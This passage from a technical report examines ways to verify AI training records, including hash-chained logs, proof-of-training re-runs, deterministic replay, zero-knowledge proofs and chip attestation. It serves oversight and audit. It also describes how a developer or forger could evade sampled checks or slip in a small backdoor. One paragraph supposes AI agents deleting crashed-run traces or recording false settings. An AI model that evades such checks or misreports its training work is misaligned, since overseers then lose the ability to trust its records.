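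When training ends, the developer logs a release entry that links the last *e*ₖ to the root hash of the released model. The model's signed manifest should also contain the last *e*ₖ. Otherwise, the developer could later write another record for the same model and present it as the real one.

The entries are tiny, but hashing the data takes time. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) treats datasets of several petabytes as a practical problem and suggests hashing only a sample of the blocks. This would be faster but considerably less secure. If the developer hashes 1% of the blocks, an intruder who changes a single block has a 99% chance of escaping notice, and an intruder who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them. Hashing all the data is easier than it sounds. The server that hashed Llama-3.1-405B for the signing study processed about 1.2 gigabytes a second. At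 that rate, a petabyte would take one server about ten days, or a hundred servers in parallel less than three hours.

Storage is the larger expense. A hash takes up 32 bytes, but the checkpoint it was computed from can take up terabytes. Nobody can examine a checkpoint once the developer deletes it, so the parties have to agree in advance which files the developer will keep and for how long.

### An attempt to delete a dataset

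Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, trained it on four datasets and logged these entries:

```
 2 March   e0        web pages, program code, books, research papers
 9 April   e1        e0 + checkpoint 1
15 May     e2        e1 + checkpoint 2
20 June    e3        e2 + final checkpoint
 1 July    release   e3 + root hash of Heron
```

In November a lawsuit alleges that the books came from a pirate site. The developer wants to show the court's auditor a training record that omits the books.

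| What the developer tries | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| It hands over three datasets and leaves the record alone | The hashes of three datasets do not produce the data root in *e*₀ |
| It replaces *e*₀ with an entry for three datasets | *e*₁ contains the old *e*₀, so the chain breaks at the first link |
| It recomputes and signs all the entries again | The chain and signatures are valid, but the log still holds the old entries, and any log proof for the new ones dates from November |
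| It attributes the old entries to a different model | The old release entry contains Heron's root hash |

Only the outside log defeats the third attempt. The developer has the signing key and can recompute five entries in a moment, so if it also ran the log, it could replace everything. The fraud would then be discovered only if someone had saved an earlier copy.

Cryptography cannot force the developer to hand over the books, but *e*₀ records that there were four datasets, so the auditor knows that one is missing and can ask for it. If a court orders the developer to destroy the books, the developer can delete the files, keep their hash and log an explanation without breaking the chain.

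Had the developer left the books out of *e*₀ in March and trained on them anyway, every check in the table would have succeeded.

### AI bills of materials and existing designs

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. The name comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. Safronov and colleagues date the formal software version to 2018, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration defined it. A company can use a software bill of materials to quickly find which of its programs contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AIBOM adds datasets, models and training settings, and the two main software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for them.

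A bill of materials standardises the format of a developer's record but does not make the record trustworthy. One that the developer fills in by hand deserves no more trust than a model card. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker can change even the checksums in them. Safronov and colleagues criticise both SPDX and CycloneDX for lacking cryptographic links between a model and its data. The formats can support such links, however. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that produces a signed CycloneDX file and links it to signed evidence from the run.

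*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the design that extends furthest beyond training. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, and expires on 2 October 2026. The design starts with a Merkle root over all training documents, then covers the weights, any compressed copy and the deployed system, which signs each answer. Every signed statement contains the hash of the one before it.

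| Design | What it records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Data, code, environment, settings and seeds, type of chip, times, outputs | The producer, through Sigstore |
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | Datasets, base model, settings, software image, resource use, outputs | The training platform |
| Safronov and colleagues | Data, code, settings and weights as separate linked objects, with known software flaws | Data providers and other signing authorities |
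| C2PA | Datasets and their divisions, software, base models, optionally each checkpoint | The model provider |
| Sharif | Training documents, licences, weights, compressed copies, deployment, answers | The provider |

Each design omits something from the list of contents above. Sharif's draft has no fields for training code, settings or seeds. Only C2PA describes a chain of checkpoints, and it accepts a record of the final model alone if the developer will not release the intermediate ones. No design requires developers to record abandoned runs. The AIBoMGen platform comes closest because it creates a record for every job. However, it writes that record only after training finishes, and it does not cover jobs that the developer runs elsewhere.

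The designs also do not require developers to log a commitment before training starts. A developer could follow any of the four designs that rely on producers' or providers' signatures and still wait to see how the model turns out before deciding what to disclose.

To deal with missing records, Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks the evidence for each model before a company trains it further or puts it into service. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and comes in a file format that can run hidden code. The gate quarantines it until the supplier provides the missing evidence. They have so far published only the design and a plan for testing it.

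If a signed dataset turns out to contain poisoned documents, users need a way to withdraw trust from every model built on it, a problem Safronov and colleagues leave to future work. Deleting the old entries would defeat the purpose of the log. Instead, the data's supplier could log a signed warning that contains the dataset's hash, and anyone who relies on a model could search for warnings about the datasets used to build it.

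### False entries and control of the recorder

The methods so far make a record tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave traces, but they do not ensure that the record was true in the first place. A developer can commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one, and an engineer can create the same false record by accidentally running the hashing program on the wrong folder.

An intruder who takes over a build system can also obtain valid signatures for malicious software, because the legitimate system did produce it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* illustrates this with LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to AI models. Early in 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM's automated build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Someone who takes over a training cluster could likewise obtain a valid record for a model with a backdoor. The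 paper argues that signed records move the need for trust from the model to whoever signs for it.

Early commitments still make lying harder. The Heron developer would have had to hide the books in March, before it knew of any lawsuit, and keep every later document consistent with the false entry. A former employee, an invoice from the data supplier or a partial repeat of the training could contradict that entry years later, and the developer could not change it to match the new evidence. The log can also number every entry under the developer's name, so the auditor can ask about any spare first entries the developer logged to choose among later.

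The people who run training should not be able to write to the record or alter the program that produces it. An engineer under pressure to meet a deadline has reasons to leave out a failed attempt or an unapproved dataset. AI agents that write training code or launch runs need the same restriction. An agent might delete the traces of a crashed run to tidy up, or enter the planned settings instead of those it used, and the same access would let an agent do either to hide something deliberately.

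AIBoMGen implements this separation. Users submit data, a model and settings through a narrow interface, and the platform trains the model, hashes the files and signs the record. Users cannot run their own code on the machines, because it could falsify or bypass the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

In their tests, producing the record took little time compared with training. They trained a small model on a computer with one consumer graphics card, for between 5 and 100 passes through its data. Training took from 13 to 231 seconds on average, and producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds each time, or 3% of the shortest training time and 0.2% of the longest. These percentages do not carry over to frontier models, because hashing time depends on the size of the files and these runs differed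 only in their number of passes.

AIBoMGen's restrictions on users are a bigger drawback, because it supports only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, while developers of large models constantly write new training code. The platform also accepts poisoned data as long as the format is valid. It signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole the key could forge any record.

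A large developer could let its engineers write any code they like and run the recorder as a separate service. The recorder would hash the data on their way to the chips, keep its signing key in a protected hardware module, and add an entry at fixed intervals so that switching it off would leave a visible gap. The hash of the recorder's own program would go into *e*₀. This would protect the record from individual employees and agents, but the company's management could still order changes to the recorder. Protecting the record from management requires an outside operator or chips that sign records themselves.

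### How long the signatures last

A signature is credible only as long as nobody but the signer can produce it. Most signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could work out the secret key from the public one, then backdate a false training record and sign it. A court comparing the false record with the genuine one would find a valid signature on each.

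Sharif's draft uses an elliptic-curve method, ECDSA P-256, for all signatures. It acknowledges that this method cannot resist a quantum computer and leaves post-quantum signatures to a later version. The need for them became more pressing in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, according to the agency's press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The discoveries remain unpublished. British officials confirmed that one exists but saw no immediate threat.

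Cryptographers disagree about what the NSA's advisory means for P-256. It lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. The public evidence does not settle the question, but a record that must last ten years should not depend on P-256 alone.

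The main replacement is ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard whose security rests on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of them support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack for quantum computers.

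A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the weakest version of ML-DSA. If *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, which grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks, so the result has little bearing on its present security. However, the panel expects the attack to improve soon.

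NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to move to them faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells those who already use ML-DSA to change nothing for now but prepare for a possible switch.

HAWK, another signature scheme and then a candidate for standardisation, fared worse in July 2026. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys for two test instances of HAWK in a few hours on one server. No deployed system was affected, but a developer choosing a scheme today cannot be sure that it will stay secure for as long as the record is needed.

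The CIRG panel recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to replace schemes in a working system "crypto agility". In a training record, this requires each entry to name its algorithms and have room for further signatures. A developer could sign every entry with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. If verifiers require both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

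A custodian, preferably not the developer, should renew existing records while their old signatures are still secure. The custodian checks the old signature, hashes the record together with that signature and its log proof, and signs the hash with a newer scheme. Renewal proves little once the old signature scheme has been broken, because the custodian can no longer tell a genuine old signature from a forged one.

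The date of the renewal needs protection too. Sharif's draft relies on trusted timestamping services, but the standard it cites, RFC 3161, uses signed timestamps, which can fail like any other signature. A hash-based timestamp avoids this problem. The custodian puts thousands of records into one Merkle tree and publishes the root in places where many people will keep copies, such as newspapers and several independent logs. If a custodian does this for Heron's record in December 2026 and P-256 is broken in 2029, a forger can then sign a false record and date it March 2026, but cannot produce a Merkle proof that connects it to the published root.

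This protection depends on the hash function, and no known quantum attack makes it practical to forge SHA-256 hashes. If SHA-256 weakens, the custodian will have to hash the original datasets and checkpoints again with a stronger function before SHA-256 fails. This is possible only if the files still exist. Hashing only the old list of hashes would not be enough, because a developer who could find two datasets with the same SHA-256 hash could swap one for the other.

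## Checking that the recorded training produced the model

A tamper-evident record may have been false when it was first written, so an overseer has to test whether the recorded data, code and settings produce the recorded weights. Repeating a large training run in full costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only part of it, or to let the developer prove that the training produced the weights without revealing its data.

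### Re-running stretches between checkpoints

In each step of training, the program takes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts those examples better. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the batches used after it and the training settings can repeat the steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a protocol for settling disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the final weights does not have the training history that produced them. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The developer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.

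The verifier first examines the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether they fit the claimed distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs the stretches with the largest movements in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, and Jia and colleagues expected invented checkpoints to have larger jumps between them. A stretch passes if the re-run ends within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint, because repeating even an honest run rarely produces exactly the same weights.

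The developer can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the published hashes prevent the developer from substituting others. The share of the data it must reveal depends on how many passes training made over the data. If the verifier re-runs a tenth of the steps, it sees a tenth of the data when training made a single pass. With ten passes and data reshuffled between them, it expects to see 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

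Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aim to establish exactly which data produced a model's weights, against any opponent with feasible resources. They call this Proof-of-Training-Data. It is a harder goal than an ownership check, which has to defeat only forgers who use less computing than honest training would take, because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes more computing than training a model. A developer that wants to hide its training data from a regulator may be willing to use much more.

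Their developer discloses a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. To judge a re-run segment, the verifier divides the gap between the two end points by the average distance that the two runs travelled:

error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½( ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ )

Here *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the reported checkpoints, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If both runs moved about 20 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.05.

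A good match is worth little if the developer could have worked backwards from finished weights to a dataset that seems to explain them. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r* )

The *d*'s are the training examples, and *r* is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed *s* fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer changes one character in one example, it gets a new seed, which gives starting weights and an order unrelated to the old ones. The developer therefore has to choose its data before it can know what weights the model will have when it reaches any given example.

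### Testing what the model has just memorised

Re-running every segment would take too much compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs less. They found that a language model briefly memorises the examples it has just trained on. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text, drops further on those examples than on similar texts the developer held back from training. The memorisation score of an example is the average loss on the held-back texts minus the loss on that example. On average, the score for a segment peaks at the first checkpoint after it and then fades. If a claimed segment shows no peak there, the model probably did not train on it at that point.

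The same idea gives an upper bound on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The cutoff is the change in score that a tenth of the held-back texts fall below. Skipped examples behave like held-back texts, so about a tenth of them should also fall below the cutoff, while examples that the model has just trained on rarely do. If 4% of the claimed examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

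The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The memorisation peak was clearer in the larger Pythia models. The researchers then skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Using only 1% of the training data, the test distinguished these segments from honestly trained ones, even when only 5% was skipped. It also detected checkpoints that they had computed without any training. Applying the new tests to every segment would add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training, not counting any re-runs.

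Secret additions are harder to detect, since the verifier cannot test the model on texts the verifier does not know about. In one trial, the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment. In another, they added 5% more from a different source, computer code. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the weights had moved unusually far in the altered segments, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy. A smaller addition would not stand out, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol cannot find inserted backdoors or copyright violations on a small scale. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the training data do not exist before the run begins.

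Later researchers found ways to cheat early versions of these protocols. The tests by Choi and colleagues defeat the attacks published before their paper, but have not been proven to defeat new ones. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) blame the repeated failures on criteria based on intuition and observation, and call for formal analysis of what distinguishes an honest record from a forged one.

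### How many segments to check

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and 10 of them are false. The verifier picks *k* segments at random, after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints, and always recognises a false segment when it re-runs one. The chance of missing all ten is

(1000 − *k*)/1000 × (999 − *k*)/999 × … × (991 − *k*)/991 ≈ (1 − *k*/1000)¹⁰

| False segments | Segments re-run | Chance of missing every false one |
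|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 35% |
| 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 300 | 70% |
| 1 | 990 | 1% |

Random checks work well against a developer that misreports a large part of its training. They would probably expose one that used twice the declared data throughout the run. But they are poor at catching a single false segment, because the verifier can reduce the risk of missing it to 1% only by repeating almost the whole run. A backdoor may need only one segment, since the roughly 250 malicious documents used in the attacks that Sharif's draft cites would fit into one.

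The verifier can improve its odds of catching a forgery by applying tests that need little compute to all the segments, then re-running the suspicious ones along with a random selection. A careful forger will try to stay below the thresholds of those tests, and can hide some changes within the allowance for differences between honest runs. If honest runs agreed exactly, the verifier could compare hashes, and changing a single example in a re-run segment would fail the check.

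### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each addition. The order of addition can therefore affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and when it adds another 4 it gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

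A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models with different numbers of processing units divide the sum differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists the number of GPUs and the batch size as further causes of variation, since both can change the order of additions. Even on one chip, delays in fetching data from memory can change which partial sum arrives first. Each of these changes alters the result only slightly, but the differences grow because every training step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

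*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes besides the order of sums. Some chips round once when they compute *a* × *b* + *c*, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip. Standard programs for loading data change the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes.

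Most training software has a deterministic mode, in which a computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, but not necessarily on other hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier separately on three types of NVIDIA GPU with identical software, seeds and deterministic settings. The three models had accuracies between 89.9% and 90.7%, but their weights differed, and they gave different scores to the same image.

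### Getting the same bits on different hardware

Srivastava and colleagues designed a scheme for holding a company accountable when a client pays it to train a model. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. A challenger, called the auditor, repeats the whole training run and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints. If the root of this tree matches the root of the trainer's, the training was correct. Otherwise, the two parties compare hashes further down their trees until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to re-run only the training between the preceding checkpoint and that one to find out who is wrong.

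The scheme fails if honest parties get different weights. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer compute with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. Two GPUs occasionally produce results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as when 2.499 and 2.501 round to 2 and 3. For results near a boundary, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

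The method reproduced training exactly across all pairs of the three GPU types, both for the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and for fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody could predict which parts would be needed.

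Having auditors repeat the training gives strong evidence as long as at least one of them is honest, but repeating an entire frontier training run would be far too expensive. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many GPUs to future work.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, extended exact repetition to a run on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Their Open-1B model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens over about a month. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip and derives each random number from the seed and a position, so the number is the same whichever chip draws it. It also keeps the sequence of examples the same for any number of machines. An auditor can therefore replay one step on a single ordinary computer by doing the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and combining the results in the original order. Gensyn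 published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a few of the 80,957 steps. The run stopped and restarted six times, and the developers confirmed each restart by comparing the hashes of repeated steps.

Exact agreement across all this hardware made training on the full cluster about 5 times slower than with standard software, and nearly 7 times slower when a hash was computed at every step. The slowdown also limited how much data Gensyn could train on. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much data, scored 61.5. According to the paper, the library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary, so auditors who use it to replay a step depend partly on Gensyn's own code.

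The guarantee that Donaghy and colleagues claim for their method, that the model was trained exactly as declared, holds only once auditors have replayed every step. Open-1B processed about 4.7 million tokens in a typical step, so 250 malicious documents of average length would take up less than a tenth of one step.

Developers have commercial reasons to want repeatable training even if no regulator asks for it. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults in production training. Reinforcement learning can become unstable when the software that generates a model's answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this discrepancy by fixing the order of additions across GPUs, and *Different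 Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) also pursues bit-for-bit consistency in reinforcement learning. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. The same paper reports that one method of fixing the order of additions reduces the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by about 20%. An auditor could benefit from this work if the developer discloses its deterministic settings and gives the auditor access to suitable hardware.

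### Proving the training in zero knowledge

Re-running a segment requires the weights and the data, which many developers will refuse to give to a foreign government or a competitor's auditor. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep both secret, but proving even one training step is slow. According to published accounts, it takes 15 to 22 minutes for VGG-11, an image model that is tiny by current standards. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated the overhead for training at about 500,000-fold.

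Existing proof systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place. They use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer must first convert the model's floating-point numbers. The difference is tolerable when proving a model's answer, but it is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know whether particular GPU operations produced particular weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only samples of the training and to check the floating-point arithmetic itself. Their design covers pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, in which a language model learns to predict text.

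Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret specification of a training step. The specification lists the model's layers, the precision of its numbers, the batch size, the seeds and how machines exchange results. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves in zero knowledge that the step followed the specification. Without this opening proof, nothing would link the commitment to an actual computation.

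During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. These results are the numbers that pass between parts of the network, such as a layer's input and output. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, the GPUs hash roughly 35 gigabytes of these numbers per step. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain.

All of these commitments come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The design therefore adds a device that the auditor owns and the developer does not control. It is attached to the network between the machines in a large cluster and hashes the partial results they exchange at every step. Because the training is deterministic, the developer can later reconstruct exactly what the network should have carried and prove that it matches the auditor's hashes. A cheaper variant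 uses network cards that sign records of the traffic they handle. It could run on existing equipment but offers weaker protection against tampering with the cards.

The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the hash chain before drawing any challenges, so the developer cannot alter the chain once it knows what the auditor will examine. A challenge names a step, an intermediate result and a random set of entries in it. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the computation on its own GPUs and feeds the values into a proof program. The program checks that each value belongs to a published hash, then that the specified multiplications, additions and roundings lead from the inputs to the sampled outputs. The auditor receives the proof but does not learn the model's weights or design.

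The proof is practical to compute because the program checks a sample of the training step's results without carrying out the step itself. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B yields about 33.5 million numbers, of which the auditor samples 4,605. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing every error is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The chance of finding any error falls to about 1.4% if only 100 numbers are wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their security argument for deviations below 1% is not a theorem.

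To catch a false step, the auditor also has to choose that step to check. One suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps includes 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs of one or several layers and 10 proofs of complete steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten complete proofs would miss them all about 90% of the time. The 10,000 small proofs provide the wide coverage, but each examines only one operation.

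Narrower claims need fewer checks. Suppose a developer promises to stay below a limit on total computing but secretly trains on twice the declared data. Half of the training steps then use examples outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding such a step. If the developer adds only 10% more data, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verifying a computing limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 proofs of complete steps.

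### Measured and estimated costs

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096, 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% of training cost | Estimated for an optimised program |
| Total burden on training at 405 billion weights | About 2–10% | Estimated |
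| Storage for 100 snapshots of the weights | 81 terabytes | Calculated from 810 gigabytes each |
| Proof of one complete step | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| All proofs in the suggested mix | About $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The measured slowdown of 1.6–8.2% is much smaller than Open-1B's factor of five because the zero-knowledge design needs deterministic results only on one type of GPU, the type on which the developer did the original work and repeats it. Open-1B has to produce the same bits on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors.

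The total for 405 billion weights uses percentages from a model less than a fiftieth of that size, which ran on a single machine. Large runs usually also split each layer among several GPUs (tensor parallelism), which must then exchange data. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the available deterministic settings for this exchange reduced its bandwidth by 64–89%. They expect a custom program to remove most of the loss but have not built it, so 10% may be too low for a real frontier run.

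The 81 terabytes hold the weights from only the latest 100 steps. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, so a developer challenged on an older step would have to replay the training from an earlier checkpoint.

The older 500,000-fold estimate is for proof systems that cover the whole computation, while the new figure is the burden on training when the auditor proves only samples. Most of the saving comes from checking less. Still, the new design shows that useful checks may not require proving the whole computation, which earlier assessments had treated as the main obstacle.

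The largest uncertainty is whether the proofs will work at all for training. Each training step uses backpropagation, which calculates backwards through the network to work out how to change each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has proved this calculation in zero knowledge with native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. Their first target is one million weights, and they warn that a fundamental obstacle at that size would force them to redesign the protocol.

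The design does not yet cover several common features of frontier training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network selects which parts of the model process each token, so the developer cannot specify the path in advance. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so the developer would have to reproduce and prove those outputs too. When a run spans several data centres, different parties may control the links that the auditor needs to observe. The auditor's devices also cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Many leading models use both mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning, so the design would leave much of their training unverified.

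Chips also occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. Nobody yet has a reliable test to tell these faults from deliberate changes, so an honest developer could fail a challenge and a dishonest one could pass off deliberate changes as faults.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a model's test performance instead of its training history, so they do not need to prove backpropagation. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the checkpoint's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and the auditor could verify the proof in under half a second. These times do not depend on how long the training took. But the proof would be equally valid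 for a model trained on stolen data, or for one with a backdoor that the test texts do not trigger.

### Showing that certain data was not used

Authors, hospitals and regulators often want to confirm that a book, a set of patient records or a collection of dangerous research papers played no part in training, which is the hardest claim to establish. The methods above test whether the data that the developer declares account for the weights. Auditors can rule out other data only if they replay every step exactly, from the random starting weights. If they check only samples of the run, they can miss a short stretch of training on undeclared data between those samples.

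A checker cannot confirm the training record from the weights either, because more than one training history may seem to account for them. Choi and colleagues note that false transcripts ending in the right weights are easy to produce unless the protocol restricts the starting weights and the order of the data. The same difficulty affects claims of "unlearning", in which a developer says it has removed the influence of certain data from a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses Proof-of-Learning logs to show that such a claim is not always well defined.

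*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Publishing the records to prove its case would violate the customers' privacy. In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits in advance to the records it has authorised for use, and the company commits to its training set. The company then proves that it trained correctly on the committed data, and an auditor checks each training example against the authorised set without seeing the records.

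The protocol works for linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models, and Sharma tested it with up to 23 input variables. Producing the proof took about 3 seconds per training step, and each membership check added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. At that rate, checking the 332 million documents in Open-1B's collection would take one machine about 17 days and produce 6.6 terabytes of proofs, which a large developer could manage. The main obstacle is proving the training itself for a language model. The protocol also uses two kinds of commitment to the training data, and the cryptography does not yet ensure that both contain the same data.

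Even a complete and accurate list of training examples would leave some influences hidden. Comparing hashes would miss a translated or lightly edited version of a book. The book could also have influenced the weights even if none of its sentences appear in the committed dataset, because the dataset could include answers from another model that was trained on the book, perhaps in an undeclared run.

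## Hardware that attests what it ran

Replaying or proving a training run afterwards is expensive and usually requires training that gives the same result twice. A chip can instead sign a statement about a computation as it runs, so nobody has to repeat it. This works even for training that cannot be reproduced, including reinforcement learning, but the overseer has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and whoever guards the machine.

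### The attestation procedure

When a protected machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then hashes the next. Engineers call such a hash a measurement. The machine folds each one into a running value:

*m*ₖ = *H*( *m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *H*(component *k*) )

The final value depends on every component, from the firmware to the program that trains or serves the model, and on their order. Software that starts later can add to this value but cannot remove an earlier component from it.

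To check what the machine is running, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The processor puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the factory, where the manufacturer certified the chip. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer's root key, and that the nonce is the one it sent. Without the nonce, a machine could present an old report from before somebody changed its software.

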